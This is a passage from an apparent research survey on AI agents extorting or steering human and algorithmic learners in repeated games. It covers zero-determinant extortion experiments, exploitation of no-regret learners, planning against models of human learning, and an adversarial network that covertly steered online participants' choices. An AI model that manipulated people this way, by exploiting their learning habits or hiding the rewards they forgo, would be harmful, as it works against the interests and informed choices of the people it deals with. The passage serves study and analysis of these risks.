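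But the programs also differed in how easily cooperation could start. The students tended to reciprocate, cooperating 81.1% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone who played tit-for-tat purely out of habit would show the same gap in cooperation without judging who was earning more. They would cooperate from start to finish with the strongly generous program, which opens with C. Against the strongly extortionate program, they would sooner or later reach mutual defection and stay there, because neither side would cooperate first.

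Hilbe and colleagues also estimated that when a student cut their cooperation by 10%, the strongly extortionate program lost €0.029 a round and the student lost €0.011. They note that this ratio of 2.6 is close to what people usually accept in experiments on costly punishment. However, the program's policy keeps the ratio near 3, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much people were willing to pay to punish.

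The mild program's results are a rough check on the inequality-aversion model. The mild program earned 47% of its maximum possible gain over mutual defection, and the strong program earned 34%. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is modest, and each program faced only 14 or 16 people. If most people had an α between 1/2 and 2 and had learned their best response, the mild program would have come much closer to its maximum.

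McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, including Hilbe, reanalysed the same data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) and compared two simulated learners. The selfish learner changes its strategy only when the change raises its own payoff. The fairness-minded learner sometimes tries to raise the players' combined payoff and sometimes to shrink the gap between their payoffs, and it gives more weight to the gap when it is large. The selfish learner comes to cooperate with both generous and extortionate programs, while the fairness-minded one does not fully cooperate with extortioners. The students looked more like the fairness-minded learner. Their cooperation started at the same level against the strongly generous and strongly extortionate programs, but in the last three rounds it was 85.4% against the generous one and 33.3% against the extortionate one.

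The comparison is evidence against the idea that the students were selfish learners who could reliably tell whether changing strategy would earn them more. They had 60 rounds of noisy feedback, so they may have been selfish but confused.

### Longer games against a known computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested both explanations with 256 students at Zhejiang University. They used Hilbe and colleagues' two strong programs and varied the length of the game and what participants were told about their opponent. The game lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and participants were told either that they were playing "a fixed computer program" or only that their opponent was fixed. Each of the eight groups had 32 students. All participants could write down the choices and scores from every round.

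| | Told that the opponent is a computer | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference in the programs' scores | Generous program earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate program earned more | Generous program earned more |

The 60-round games without the information reproduced the German result, so using different students did not cause the reversal. Extortion earned more than generosity only when people had both the information and the time, with the extortionate program averaging 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs earned more than 3 a round, which no generous program did. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier preprint on the same condition, reports that people averaged 1.70 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity.

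In the long, informed games, people's cooperation with the extortionate program rose gradually, from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Xu and colleagues explain the slow start by noting that defecting always brings a higher score in the current round, whatever happened in the previous one. A person has to compare longer stretches of play to notice that cooperating leads to a higher total score.

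Lack of practice cannot fully explain why people held out. People who played 500 rounds without knowing about the computer had just as much time to learn, yet they cooperated less with the extortionate program as the game went on. Their beliefs about the opponent must also have mattered. McAvoy and colleagues state that the gap between the two programs disappears once people know they face a computer, but in Wang and colleagues' data this is true only of the 500-round games. In the 60-round games, people who knew they faced a computer still cooperated significantly more with the generous program.

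Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness and reciprocity from a machine. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that people cooperated 61% of the time after the extortionate program defected, compared with 22% after a defection in the German experiment. The German figure covers all four programs, so the comparison is loose. This weaker reciprocity would also have helped people learn, because someone who keeps cooperating after a defection sees what steady cooperation earns.

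The result can also be read another way, because people who are told they face "a fixed computer program" learn that the opponent is not human and may also infer that its policy will not change. Someone who is holding out to discipline the opponent should then stop, however much they dislike the unequal split. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way. The distinction matters for AI agents that learn, because people would know that such an agent is a machine but would have good reason to think that resistance might change its behaviour.

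It is also unclear how much of the remaining defection was a protest. In the long, informed games, people cooperated with the generous program only 65% of the time, about as often as with the extortionate one. Cooperating with a generous program is both fairer and more profitable than defecting, so those defections must have had other causes, such as experimenting, confusion or a wish to come out ahead. The same causes could account for much of the defection against the extortionate program.

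In *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, Pulcu (2024) argues that people fail to escape extortion, but the evidence is indirect. Fifty people made offers to two computerized opponents in ultimatum games, which Pulcu then converted into prisoner's dilemmas. The more selfish opponent ended up with more than the people did. However, it accepted or rejected each offer by a fixed formula and was not designed to enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, so the study did not test a zero-determinant strategy.

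### When people extort one another

In the experiments above, researchers supplied the extortionate policy. But Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, looked for extortion between human players over 49 rounds. Some pairs played the ordinary game. In other pairs, one randomly chosen player could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead. In a third group, either player could win the bonus.

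Without a bonus, people cooperated in 55% of rounds, and nine players showed a pattern of generosity. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35%, and average earnings from the game itself fell from €0.23 to €0.19 a round. Some players now showed a pattern that resembled extortion. When their partners cooperated more, both players earned more, but the extortioner's earnings rose faster. The partners often defected in response, apparently to discipline the extortioners. The extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds, and most of those with the one-sided bonus became less cooperative.

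Extortion paid only because of the bonus. Without it, the extortioners would have earned less than players in the generous pairs. The bonus was also very large for this game, since 49 rounds at €0.19 come to a little over €9. Becks and Milinski inferred only indirectly, from the pattern of payoffs, that these players followed a zero-determinant strategy. They say they could not formally prove strict extortion in the group where either player could win the bonus.

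The result suggests that an agent's objective affects whether it keeps extorting. An AI that maximizes its own earnings has a reason to lower χ when people resist, but one rewarded for finishing ahead of the person may do best to keep extorting even when both end up poorer.

Extortion between people can also succeed without a bonus if the game gives one side more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* notes earlier successes in games where a group has to reach a fixed total of contributions. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, studied a trust game with two unequal roles, a truster and a trustee. The truster does best by cooperating if the trustee cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The trustee never loses by defecting in a single round, so is tempted to cooperate only as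 often as needed to keep the truster cooperating. This strategy is a fixed mix of actions, like the near-even mix in the U/D game, and is much simpler than a zero-determinant strategy.

Players met a new partner in each round. The experimenters showed some trusters only what the trustee had done in the previous round, and showed others how often the trustee had cooperated in all earlier rounds. When players chose round by round, 10 of the 29 trustees whose cooperation rate was visible earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. When players submitted a strategy in advance, 17 of 29 did. None of the 27 trustees whose partners saw only the last action did so in either format.

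A truster who sees only one action cannot tell a trustee who defects a quarter of the time from one who always defects. If the truster forgives single defections, the trustee can defect all the time, so the truster has to punish every one. A truster who sees the full record can tolerate some defection and withdraw if it exceeds a certain level. The trustee then has a reason to stay just within that level, and extortion becomes part of a Nash equilibrium.

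None of the trusters who saw the trustee's record insisted on full cooperation. The most common demand was that the trustee cooperate at least half the time, and roughly a fifth of these trusters accepted the minimum of a quarter. D'Arcangelo and colleagues note that people are much less tolerant in ultimatum games, where rarely more than 10% accept the worst offers. Publishing an AI agent's record of past behaviour could therefore make it easier for the agent to extort people, by letting it commit to cooperating just often enough for people to keep trusting it.

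## How far no-regret learners can be exploited

An extortionate program cannot rely on people to learn their best response, as the German students showed. Learning algorithms are easier to predict because many are proven to keep their regret low. Theorists have used that guarantee alone to work out how much a leader can earn against such an algorithm in the long run. These results apply only in part to people, whose regret is not guaranteed to stay low.

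### Regret and multiplicative weights

Let r(b, t) be what action b would have paid the learner in round t, given the leader's move in that round, and let bₜ be the action the learner actually played. Over T rounds, its regret is:

Regret = max over b of Σₜ r(b, t) − Σₜ r(bₜ, t)

The first sum is what the best single action in hindsight would have earned, and the second is what the learner earned. With a no-regret algorithm, this difference grows more slowly than T whatever the leader does, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

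A learner that always plays the action with the highest running total can still have high regret. In Hartline's two-action example, the leading action always has a payoff of zero in the next round. The learner therefore gets zero in total, although playing either action throughout would have given a payoff in about half the rounds. The multiplicative weights algorithm avoids this by randomizing. If payoffs lie between 0 and h, and U(b) is the total payoff action b would have given so far, the algorithm plays b with a probability proportional to its weight, (1 + ε)^(U(b)/h). The learning rate ε sets how strongly the algorithm reacts to past payoffs. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles every time its payoff would have been 1.

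With k actions, T rounds and a learning rate of √(ln k / T), the average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / T), where h is the payoff range. For three actions, this bound is 27% of the payoff range over 60 rounds and 7% over 1,000.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of algorithms that Deng and colleagues call mean-based. A mean-based algorithm rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. More exactly, if an action trails another by more than γT, the algorithm plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

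### Securing the Stackelberg value

A leader can limit the learner's mistakes by repeating one mixed strategy. If each wrong response lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least c, the expected number of wrong responses is at most the learner's total regret divided by c. In the U/D game, for example, a wrong response lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 when the AI plays D 60% of the time. A learner using multiplicative weights would then be expected to make at most about 263 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 2,630 in 100,000, so the maximum share of rounds with mistakes falls from about 26% to under 3%.

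At the exact Stackelberg mix, c can be zero, so the leader must shift its mix slightly, as in the U/D game. Shifting works only if some mix makes the desired response strictly best. Deng and colleagues guarantee that such a mix exists by assuming the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning an action that some alternative always matches or beats.

### A game in two halves

Deng and colleagues use the following game to show that a leader can sometimes do much better. The leader's payoff comes first, and 0.1 stands in for a small number that they let shrink towards zero.

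| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, for a payoff of 2, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid. Right is a best response only if the leader plays Top at least half the time, and the leader's average payoff from Right is then at most 0. Left also gives the leader 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

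Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the leader plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner always plays the action with the highest running total, which a mean-based algorithm approximates in a long game.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action | Leader's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
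| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (game over) | 900 |

The leader earns nothing in the first half, but its play leaves Mid with a very poor payoff record for the learner. From round 501 onwards, Mid would earn the learner 1 in every round, but making up the deficit takes 500 rounds, and by then the game is over. The leader averages 0.9 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0, and the average approaches 1 as the small number shrinks.

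The learner ends with no regret. It earned 50 from Left while the leader played Top, lost the 50 when the leader switched, and then got nothing from Right. Its total is zero, and no single action played throughout would have earned more.

Whether the scheme harmed the learner again depends on the baseline. If the leader had played Top throughout, the learner would have earned 100 in total, so by that comparison it lost 100. If the learner had moved from Left to Mid instead of to Right, it would have earned 450 more than it did.

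In this game, mean-based algorithms are manipulable in Hartline's technical sense, because the leader's advantage over the Stackelberg value does not vanish. If the learner were a person, the leader's plan would also be manipulation in the ordinary sense, because someone who knew the plan would switch to Mid halfway through.

The leader can plan such schemes by plotting the running totals as a point. Only the differences between the totals matter, so with three actions the point lies on a plane divided into three regions, one for each response. Each of the leader's moves shifts the point in a fixed direction. In the game above, its path runs through the Left region, crosses into the Right region and stops at the border with Mid. Deng and colleagues prove that finding the best fixed schedule against mean-based learners amounts to finding the best path of this kind, but they leave open how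 to compute it in general.

### Swap regret

The learner's mistake was to keep playing Right while the leader was playing only Bottom. Ordinary regret misses this because it considers just one replacement for the whole game. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action:

Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ r(π(bₜ), t) − Σₜ r(bₜ, t)

Here π is a rule such as replacing every Right with Mid and keeping all other moves the same. That swap would have gained the learner 450, or 0.45 a round.

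If a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the leader's long-run average payoff cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. To see why, we can group the rounds by the learner's action. If Right, for example, was not a best response to the leader's mix of actions in the rounds where the learner played it, swapping it for a better action would have gained the learner a fixed amount per round. Such groups can therefore make up only a negligible share of all rounds. In the other groups, the learner's action was a best response to the leader's mix, so by definition the leader averaged at most the Stackelberg value. The same limit therefore applies to its long-run average over the whole game.

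The proof also shows why a learner with two actions is safe with an ordinary no-regret algorithm. The possible swaps are always playing the first action, always playing the second, and exchanging the two. Low regret rules out a large gain from either of the first two swaps, and the gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of those two gains, so it can't be large either.

One way to build a no-swap-regret algorithm is to run a separate no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner is likely to play its action. In the two-halves game, the copy for Right gets little data until the leader switches to Bottom. Mid's low payoffs in the first half therefore barely affect this copy, and it soon moves to Mid.

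Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm can incur swap regret R, there is a game in which a leader earns a total of R/2 more than the Stackelberg value. They design the game around the algorithm's weakness, so the theorem does not show how often such games arise in practice.

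Protection is harder when the learner has private information that varies from round to round, such as how much a buyer wants an item that day. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value is not enough. Hartline describes a pricing game, which Braverman and colleagues first analysed in 2018, where a seller can extract a mean-based buyer's entire gain from trade. Ordinary monopoly pricing would leave the buyer some of that gain.

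Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, work out the most a leader could earn against any no-regret learner in a given game. In the two-halves game, their formula gives about 1.05 a round. Some no-regret algorithm would let the leader earn that much, but it may be an unusual one. Brown and colleagues show that in some games a leader can't earn the maximum against any mean-based learner, because the learner would have to play actions that are always inferior.

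### When the leader does not know the learner's payoffs

The results so far assume that the leader knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that without this knowledge, no strategy secures the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner.

In their proof, the leader gets nothing from Top. From Bottom it gets 1 if the learner plays Left and a small amount, say 0.1, if the learner plays Right. The leader faces one of two learners without knowing which. A stubborn learner always does better with Right, so the leader can earn at most 0.1 from it, by playing Bottom every time. A matching learner gets 1 for answering Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and nothing otherwise. If the leader played Top slightly more than half the time, the matching learner would play Left and the leader would earn about 0.5.

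Suppose the learner keeps playing Right. To get its 0.1 from a stubborn learner, the leader has to play Bottom nearly all the time. Right is also the matching learner's best response to Bottom, so a matching learner can keep playing Right with almost no regret. The leader then sees the same behaviour from both learners and earns 0.1 from each.

The leader could play Top for a while to see whether the learner moves to Left. However, a test short enough to cost the leader a negligible share of its earnings is also cheap for the learner to ignore. If the leader tests for too long, the learner in the proof switches to a standard no-regret algorithm and so keeps its guarantee. Hiding its preferences pays the matching learner well, since it earns nearly 1 a round instead of the 0.5 it would get at the Stackelberg equilibrium. (Users who misreport to their own learning agents exploit a similar advantage.)

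The theorem by Zhang and colleagues uses a learner tailored to the leader's algorithm, so it does not show that ordinary learners hide what they want. In Chasnov and colleagues' cursor experiments, the AI steered people without knowing their costs because people settled on a good response to each rule within seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also show that it would be enough for the leader to have a good estimate of which response each of its mixed strategies leads to. It does not need the learner's exact payoffs, because doubling them all, or adding a bonus that depends only on the leader's move, leaves every best response unchanged. The leader then chooses a mixed strategy a safe distance inside the region that leads to the response it wants. If the learner's total regret over T rounds grows like √T and the estimate is accurate enough, the leader's shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/4),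 so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

The leader can obtain such an estimate quickly for some learners, such as one with two actions who always shifts towards the better response to the leader's last mix. The direction of each shift shows which side of the tipping point that mix is on, so the leader can halve the range of possible tipping points with every test. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the leader sees the learner's probabilities. An AI playing with a person usually sees only the person's choices, and would need many rounds to estimate the probabilities behind them.

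### How long the tests take

Brown and colleagues reach a more favourable result for the leader by assuming more about the learner. Their learner keeps its regret low at every stage of the game, whereas Zhang and colleagues require low regret only at the end. Brown's learner therefore cannot ignore a long test early in the game. The leader plays one mix of actions until it dominates the learner's history, observes the response, and then tries another mix.

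These tests can take extremely long because each one has to outweigh everything that came before it. Even if each test only had to be as long as all the previous rounds combined, 20 tests would take about a million rounds. Brown and colleagues prove that the number of rounds the leader needs can grow exponentially with the number of the leader's actions when the learner is mean-based. In the same games, it grows only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. Learners with low regret over every stretch of the game, not just from the start, also respond quickly to tests.

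A long memory therefore makes a learner exploitable by leaders who know its payoffs, but can protect it from leaders who don't. A no-swap-regret learner limits how much the leader can gain by exploiting it, but in these games it reveals its preferences sooner.

### Several learners at once

Even a leader who knows everyone's payoffs may not get the Stackelberg value when it faces more than one learner. In one example from *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022), the leader is a human and the learners are two algorithms. The algorithms get 1 each if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, while the human gets 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other. If the algorithms start on the outcome that gives the human 0, they have no regret about staying there, and the human never gets the Stackelberg value, which is 1 under the usual definition.

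The guarantee still fails if we assume that the learners settle on the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the leader. In a variant of the game, the human leader would get 0 under that assumption, but the two algorithms cycle through three outcomes and the human averages −1/3. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee that allows the learners' actions to be correlated, as they are in this cycle. An AI that tries to steer a group of people faces the same difficulty, because each person is also adapting to the others.

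### Reputation without regret

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Fudenberg and Levine derived a similar guarantee for the leader from different assumptions. Their followers update by Bayes' rule and start with a small prior probability μ that the leader always plays its best single-action commitment.

Suppose a follower cooperates with the leader's plan only if they think the probability of the committed action is above p. Each time they think the probability is lower and then see the action, their belief that the leader is committed rises by a factor of at least 1/p. If that belief starts at μ, this can happen at most ln μ / ln p times, because a probability cannot exceed 1. With μ = 1% and p = 1/2, the limit is six. In the U/D game, an AI that always played D would therefore lose at most six rounds to the follower playing L. A sufficiently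 patient leader thus earns at least about the value of that commitment in every Nash equilibrium.

This limit does not grow with the length of the game, unlike the mistakes a no-regret learner is allowed. But it fails for a follower who assigns zero probability to commitment. A person who meets the same AI every day might gain by holding out for better treatment later, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's followers gain nothing by it because each plays only one round.

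### What carries over to people

Regret compares what the learner earned with what another action would have earned if the leader had made the same moves. This comparison can mislead when the leader reacts to the learner, because another action could have changed the leader's moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more if the other player's moves are held fixed. The students who cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs therefore had an average regret of at least 0.68 units a round, even though cooperating made the programs more generous towards them. They would have earned less as no-regret learners.

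An extortionate program would earn less from a no-regret algorithm than from a person who cooperates fully. The algorithm would drift towards constant defection, and because it has only two actions, the program could average no more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, which is 1 in that game. A person who cooperates fully gives the strongly extortionate program 3.73 a round.

There is indirect evidence that low regret describes people better in other settings. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti (2017) inferred participants' private values in several experiments by assuming that values implying lower regret were more likely. Their predictions outperformed those of classical models. But keeping regret fairly low is easier in an ordinary experiment than against a leader who is trying to mislead you.

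People also play too few rounds for the long-run theorems to be very informative. The table below gives calculated results for the two-halves plan against multiplicative weights, with the learning rate set to √(ln 3 / T). The Stackelberg value is 0.

| Rounds | Leader's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 60 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 |

Over 60 rounds, the plan loses money because the learner is still choosing largely at random. Playing Top throughout would do worse, at about −1.0 a round. This algorithm sees what every action would have paid, so it has more to learn from than people who see only the payoff from the action they chose. For an algorithm that sees only the payoff from its chosen action, a bound that Hartline cites allows an average regret of up to 62% of the payoff range over 60 rounds with three actions.

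Small stakes weaken the guarantees further. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader can get a prize only if the learner plays Left, but the learner earns slightly more by playing Right. Suppose the prize is a dollar and the learner's difference is one cent. A person who plays Left half the time out of indifference then has a regret of half a cent a round, and the leader earns 50 cents a round, although its Stackelberg value is zero.

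Finally, people may not weigh all their experience equally. A person who always chose the action with the best overall record would give the leader its full 0.9 in the two-halves game, even over 60 rounds. Someone who judged by the last ten rounds would stay on Right for only four or five rounds before Mid looked at least as good. Both people would be about equally easy to teach with a constant strategy, so an AI would have to find out how a person's memory works before it could tell whether the scheme would be worthwhile. One way to do that is to fit learning rules to people's choices.

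## Planning against a model of human learning

Once an AI has fitted a learning rule to a person's choices, it can predict how each move will affect the person's next choice and plan several rounds ahead. People sometimes do the same to each other. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) called this strategic teaching in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*. In their model, adaptive learners respond only to their past experience, while sophisticated players forecast what the others will do. A farsighted sophisticated player chooses the plan with the highest long-run payoff, which may mean losing money early to teach the learners a useful habit.

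Camerer and colleagues tested the model on repeated trust games and on contests won by whoever guesses closest to a set fraction of the average guess. The model described and predicted people's choices better than one with only adaptive learners. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002), a follow-up with 25,000 observations, reports only a modest improvement over a rival model in which players best-respond with random errors. In later work, a program takes the teacher's place.

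### Experience-weighted attraction

The adaptive learners in these models follow a rule called experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which Camerer and Ho proposed in 1999. As *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) explains, EWA combines the older ideas of reinforcement learning, in which players repeat moves that have worked well, and belief learning, in which they predict the other player's moves and respond to the prediction. EWA fits experimental data better than either alone, because people use both their past results and their predictions about the other player.

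The person carries a score for each action b, called its attraction, Z(b). After each round, the attractions change as follows:

new Z(b) = (1 − α) × old Z(b) + [1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)] × w(b) × u(b)

Here u(b) is what b would have paid against the AI's actual move. The weight w(b) is 1 for the action the person played and δ for every other action. (The full rule also counts rounds of experience, and early rounds move the attractions more. The count soon levels off, which gives the formula above.) The person then chooses b with probability

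P(b) = exp(Z(b)/τ) / Σ exp(Z(b′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all of their actions.

| Parameter | What it controls | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Forgetting | Old rounds keep their influence | Only recent rounds count |
| δ | Weight on payoffs from actions not played | Reinforcement learning | Belief learning |
| κ | How payoffs build up | Attractions behave like averages | Attractions behave like running totals |
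| τ | Randomness of choice | Nearly always the highest attraction | Nearly random |

In an example of one update, an AI controls a traffic light and a driver decides whether to drive or stop. The AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Driver drives | Driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| AI shows green | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| AI shows red | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Let α = 0.1, κ = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, so the term in square brackets is 0.55. The driver slightly favours stopping and stops. The AI shows green.

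| | Driving | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Old attraction | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| What remains after forgetting | 0.27 | 0.288 |
| Payoff against green | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 1 |
| Amount added (0.55 × weight × payoff) | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| New attraction | 0.49 | 0.343 |

This round raises the driver's chance of driving from 12% to almost 100%, because τ is so small that the driver chooses the better-scoring action 99% of the time even when its score is only 0.05 higher. With τ = 0.1, the same round would raise the chance from 45% to 81%.

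### Steering as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a decision maker who observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The chances of each new state depend only on the current state and the action. EWA fits this description, because the current attractions contain everything in the person's history that affects their next choice. The attractions are therefore the state, the AI's move is the control, and the AI's payoff is the reward. The value V(z) of facing a person with attractions z satisfies

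V(z) = max over a of Σ P(b | z) × [u_AI(a, b) + γV(z′)]

The sum runs over the person's possible actions b, and z′ is the attractions after the AI plays a and the person plays b. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the AI gives later rounds. An AI that knows the formula and sees both players' moves can calculate the attractions.

In the example above, before the update, showing green would earn the AI an average of 0.27 in the current round and showing red would earn it 0.45. An AI that maximized only its current payoff would show red. The driver would then keep stopping, and the AI would earn about 0.5 in each later round. If the AI shows green instead, it earns 0.18 less now, but the driver then starts driving and the AI earns 0.8 in each later round. With γ = 0.8, always showing green is worth about 3.5 in total and always showing red about 2.5. The driver gains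 as well, because driving on green earns them 0.8 instead of 0.5.

In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) solved this kind of problem for an AI facing Q-learners. A Q-learner estimates the payoff of each of its actions. After playing an action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the payoff it received. It is a naive learner, meaning it adapts as if the other player were a fixed part of the environment. Its estimates can take any value within a range, which gives the AI infinitely many states to plan for. Arslantas and colleagues cut each range into as many as 100 intervals and treated all values within an interval alike. This leaves finitely many states, so standard dynamic programming can solve the problem.

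They prove that the planning error shrinks as the intervals get narrower, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that their own results are accurate. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and the settings they used, it allows an error of about 177 in a quantity that cannot exceed 5. Their simulations are better evidence that the method works. In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When a planning AI replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% because the AI defected while getting the learner to cooperate, and the AI's utility rose from 0.104 to 0.205.

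The effect of the AI's planning on the learners depended on whether they shared its objective. In a game where an AI and two Q-learners had the same objective, planning raised everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. When the objectives were opposed, planning cut the AI's average loss from 0.147 to 0.081, and each learner's average gain fell by the same amount.

### Three games with a simulated human

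Two of the three researchers then built the same kind of controller for an EWA learner. No person took part; the learner they describe as a human is the formula above with the parameters from the traffic-light example, which comes from their work. They chose κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5 to place the learner between reinforcement and belief learning, and did not estimate the values from anyone's behaviour.

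In each game, two EWA learners first played each other. A planning AI then replaced one of them, knowing the other's parameters. In a third condition, the AI had two candidate sets of parameters and had to work out from the human's choices which was more likely. In the zero-sum game, the human's utilities are the negative of the AI's.

| Game and player | Two learners | AI knows the parameters | AI has two candidates |
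|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, AI | 0.330 | 0.439 | 0.368 |
| Coordination, human | 0.327 | 0.408 | 0.329 |
| Anti-coordination, AI | 0.210 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| Anti-coordination, human | 0.239 | −0.501 | −0.502 |
| Zero-sum, AI | 0.016 | 0.360 | 0.251 |
| Zero-sum, human | −0.016 | −0.360 | −0.251 |

In the traffic light game, which is the coordination game, both players gained from the AI's planning, but the researchers' explanation does not fit their payoff table. They write that the AI moves the driver towards a more favourable outcome in which the light is green and the driver stops. That outcome gives the AI 0.2 and the driver 0.1, the driver's lowest payoff in the game. The gains more plausibly come from driving on green, which the researchers report also became more common.

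Stopping on green probably became more common too. It is the only outcome that gives the AI a higher payoff than the driver, by 0.1. If the utilities are weighted averages of the payoffs, as in the Q-learning work, the AI's lead of 0.03 means that at least 30% of the weight fell on that outcome. A likely reason is that the AI was showing green to drivers who had not yet learned to go. With γ = 0.8, the first ten rounds carry 89% of the weight, so any payoff the AI loses while teaching drivers counts heavily.

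The size of these utilities is hard to interpret. By the same formulas, an AI that always showed green to a driver with equal starting attractions would score about 0.74, far above the reported 0.439. The model does not specify the starting attractions, which matter a lot when early rounds dominate.

In the anti-coordination game, two companies each target either the high-end or the mass market. If both choose the mass market, each earns 0.5, and if both choose the high end, each loses 1. If they split, the high-end company earns 1 and the other loses 0.5. When two learners played each other, they mostly shared the mass market. The planning AI took the high end and pushed the human into the mass market, where the human lost 0.5 a round.

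The AI did not need to exploit a quirk of the human's learning to get this result. The mass market is the human's best response to an AI that targets the high end, and this pair of choices is both a Nash equilibrium and the AI's Stackelberg outcome. The human's −0.501 is also almost exactly what they could guarantee by always choosing the mass market. The AI gave up a lot of utility to reach this outcome. If the utilities are again weighted averages, the two figures together imply that about a quarter of the weight fell on rounds in which both companies targeted the high end and lost 1 each.

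When the AI targets the high end and the human correctly chooses the mass market, the human loses 0.5, which lowers the attraction of the mass market. The human would have lost 1 at the high end, and weighting that loss by δ = 0.5 lowers the attraction of the high end by the same amount. The human therefore learns nothing from a correct response. With the second candidate's parameters, κ = 0.6 and δ = 0.4, a correct response would make the high end look better relative to the mass market, and the human would return to it every six or seven rounds. Whether the simulated human accepts the AI's commitment thus depends on modest differences in parameters that nobody measured.

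In the zero-sum game, the AI does exploit the learning rule. The AI attacks with either deceptive emails or malware, and the human chooses which one to defend against. The AI gets 1 if the human chooses wrongly and loses 1 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is zero, because the human can hold the AI's average payoff to zero by best-responding to any fixed mix or by tossing a coin. The AI's 0.360 comes from anticipating a human who nearly always plays the action with the higher attraction. Having only two actions protects a no-regret learner from such exploitation in the long run, but a learner this predictable can have high regret.

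### A network fitted to people's choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) applied the same idea to real people and replaced the formula with a recurrent neural network. This kind of network updates an internal state with each input, so it can summarize a history without a researcher deciding in advance what matters in it.

They first trained the network to predict people's next choices, using data from people who played the task under ordinary conditions. They then froze this learner model and trained an AI, which they call the adversary, to steer it, because training directly on people would have taken far too many rounds. The adversary took the learner model's internal state as input, chose the next rewards or images to show, and was rewarded based on what the learner model did. Finally, the adversary faced new participants online.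 The learner model now received each participant's choices instead of making its own, and supplied its internal state to the adversary.

The first task was a two-armed bandit, in which participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square with unknown rewards. After each choice, they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would carry a reward. It tried to make people choose one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it could not simply reward the target more often.

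The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary managed 76.4% against the learner model, which Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted to 484 earlier players. In simulations, they saw how it worked:

- It rewarded the target repeatedly at the start. Once the learner model had settled on the target, it paid out less often, which saved rewards for later.
- It placed the other square's rewards on rounds when the learner model was unlikely to choose that square, so they went unseen.
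- After a choice of the other square, it briefly made the target pay more often.
- When a simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try elsewhere, it put a reward on the other square in exactly that round.

The 70% figure measures influence, not harm. Someone who always chose the target would have collected 25 rewards, the same as someone who never chose it. The steering was still manipulation in the sense used here, because the adversary acted covertly and depended on people not noticing the rewards they missed.

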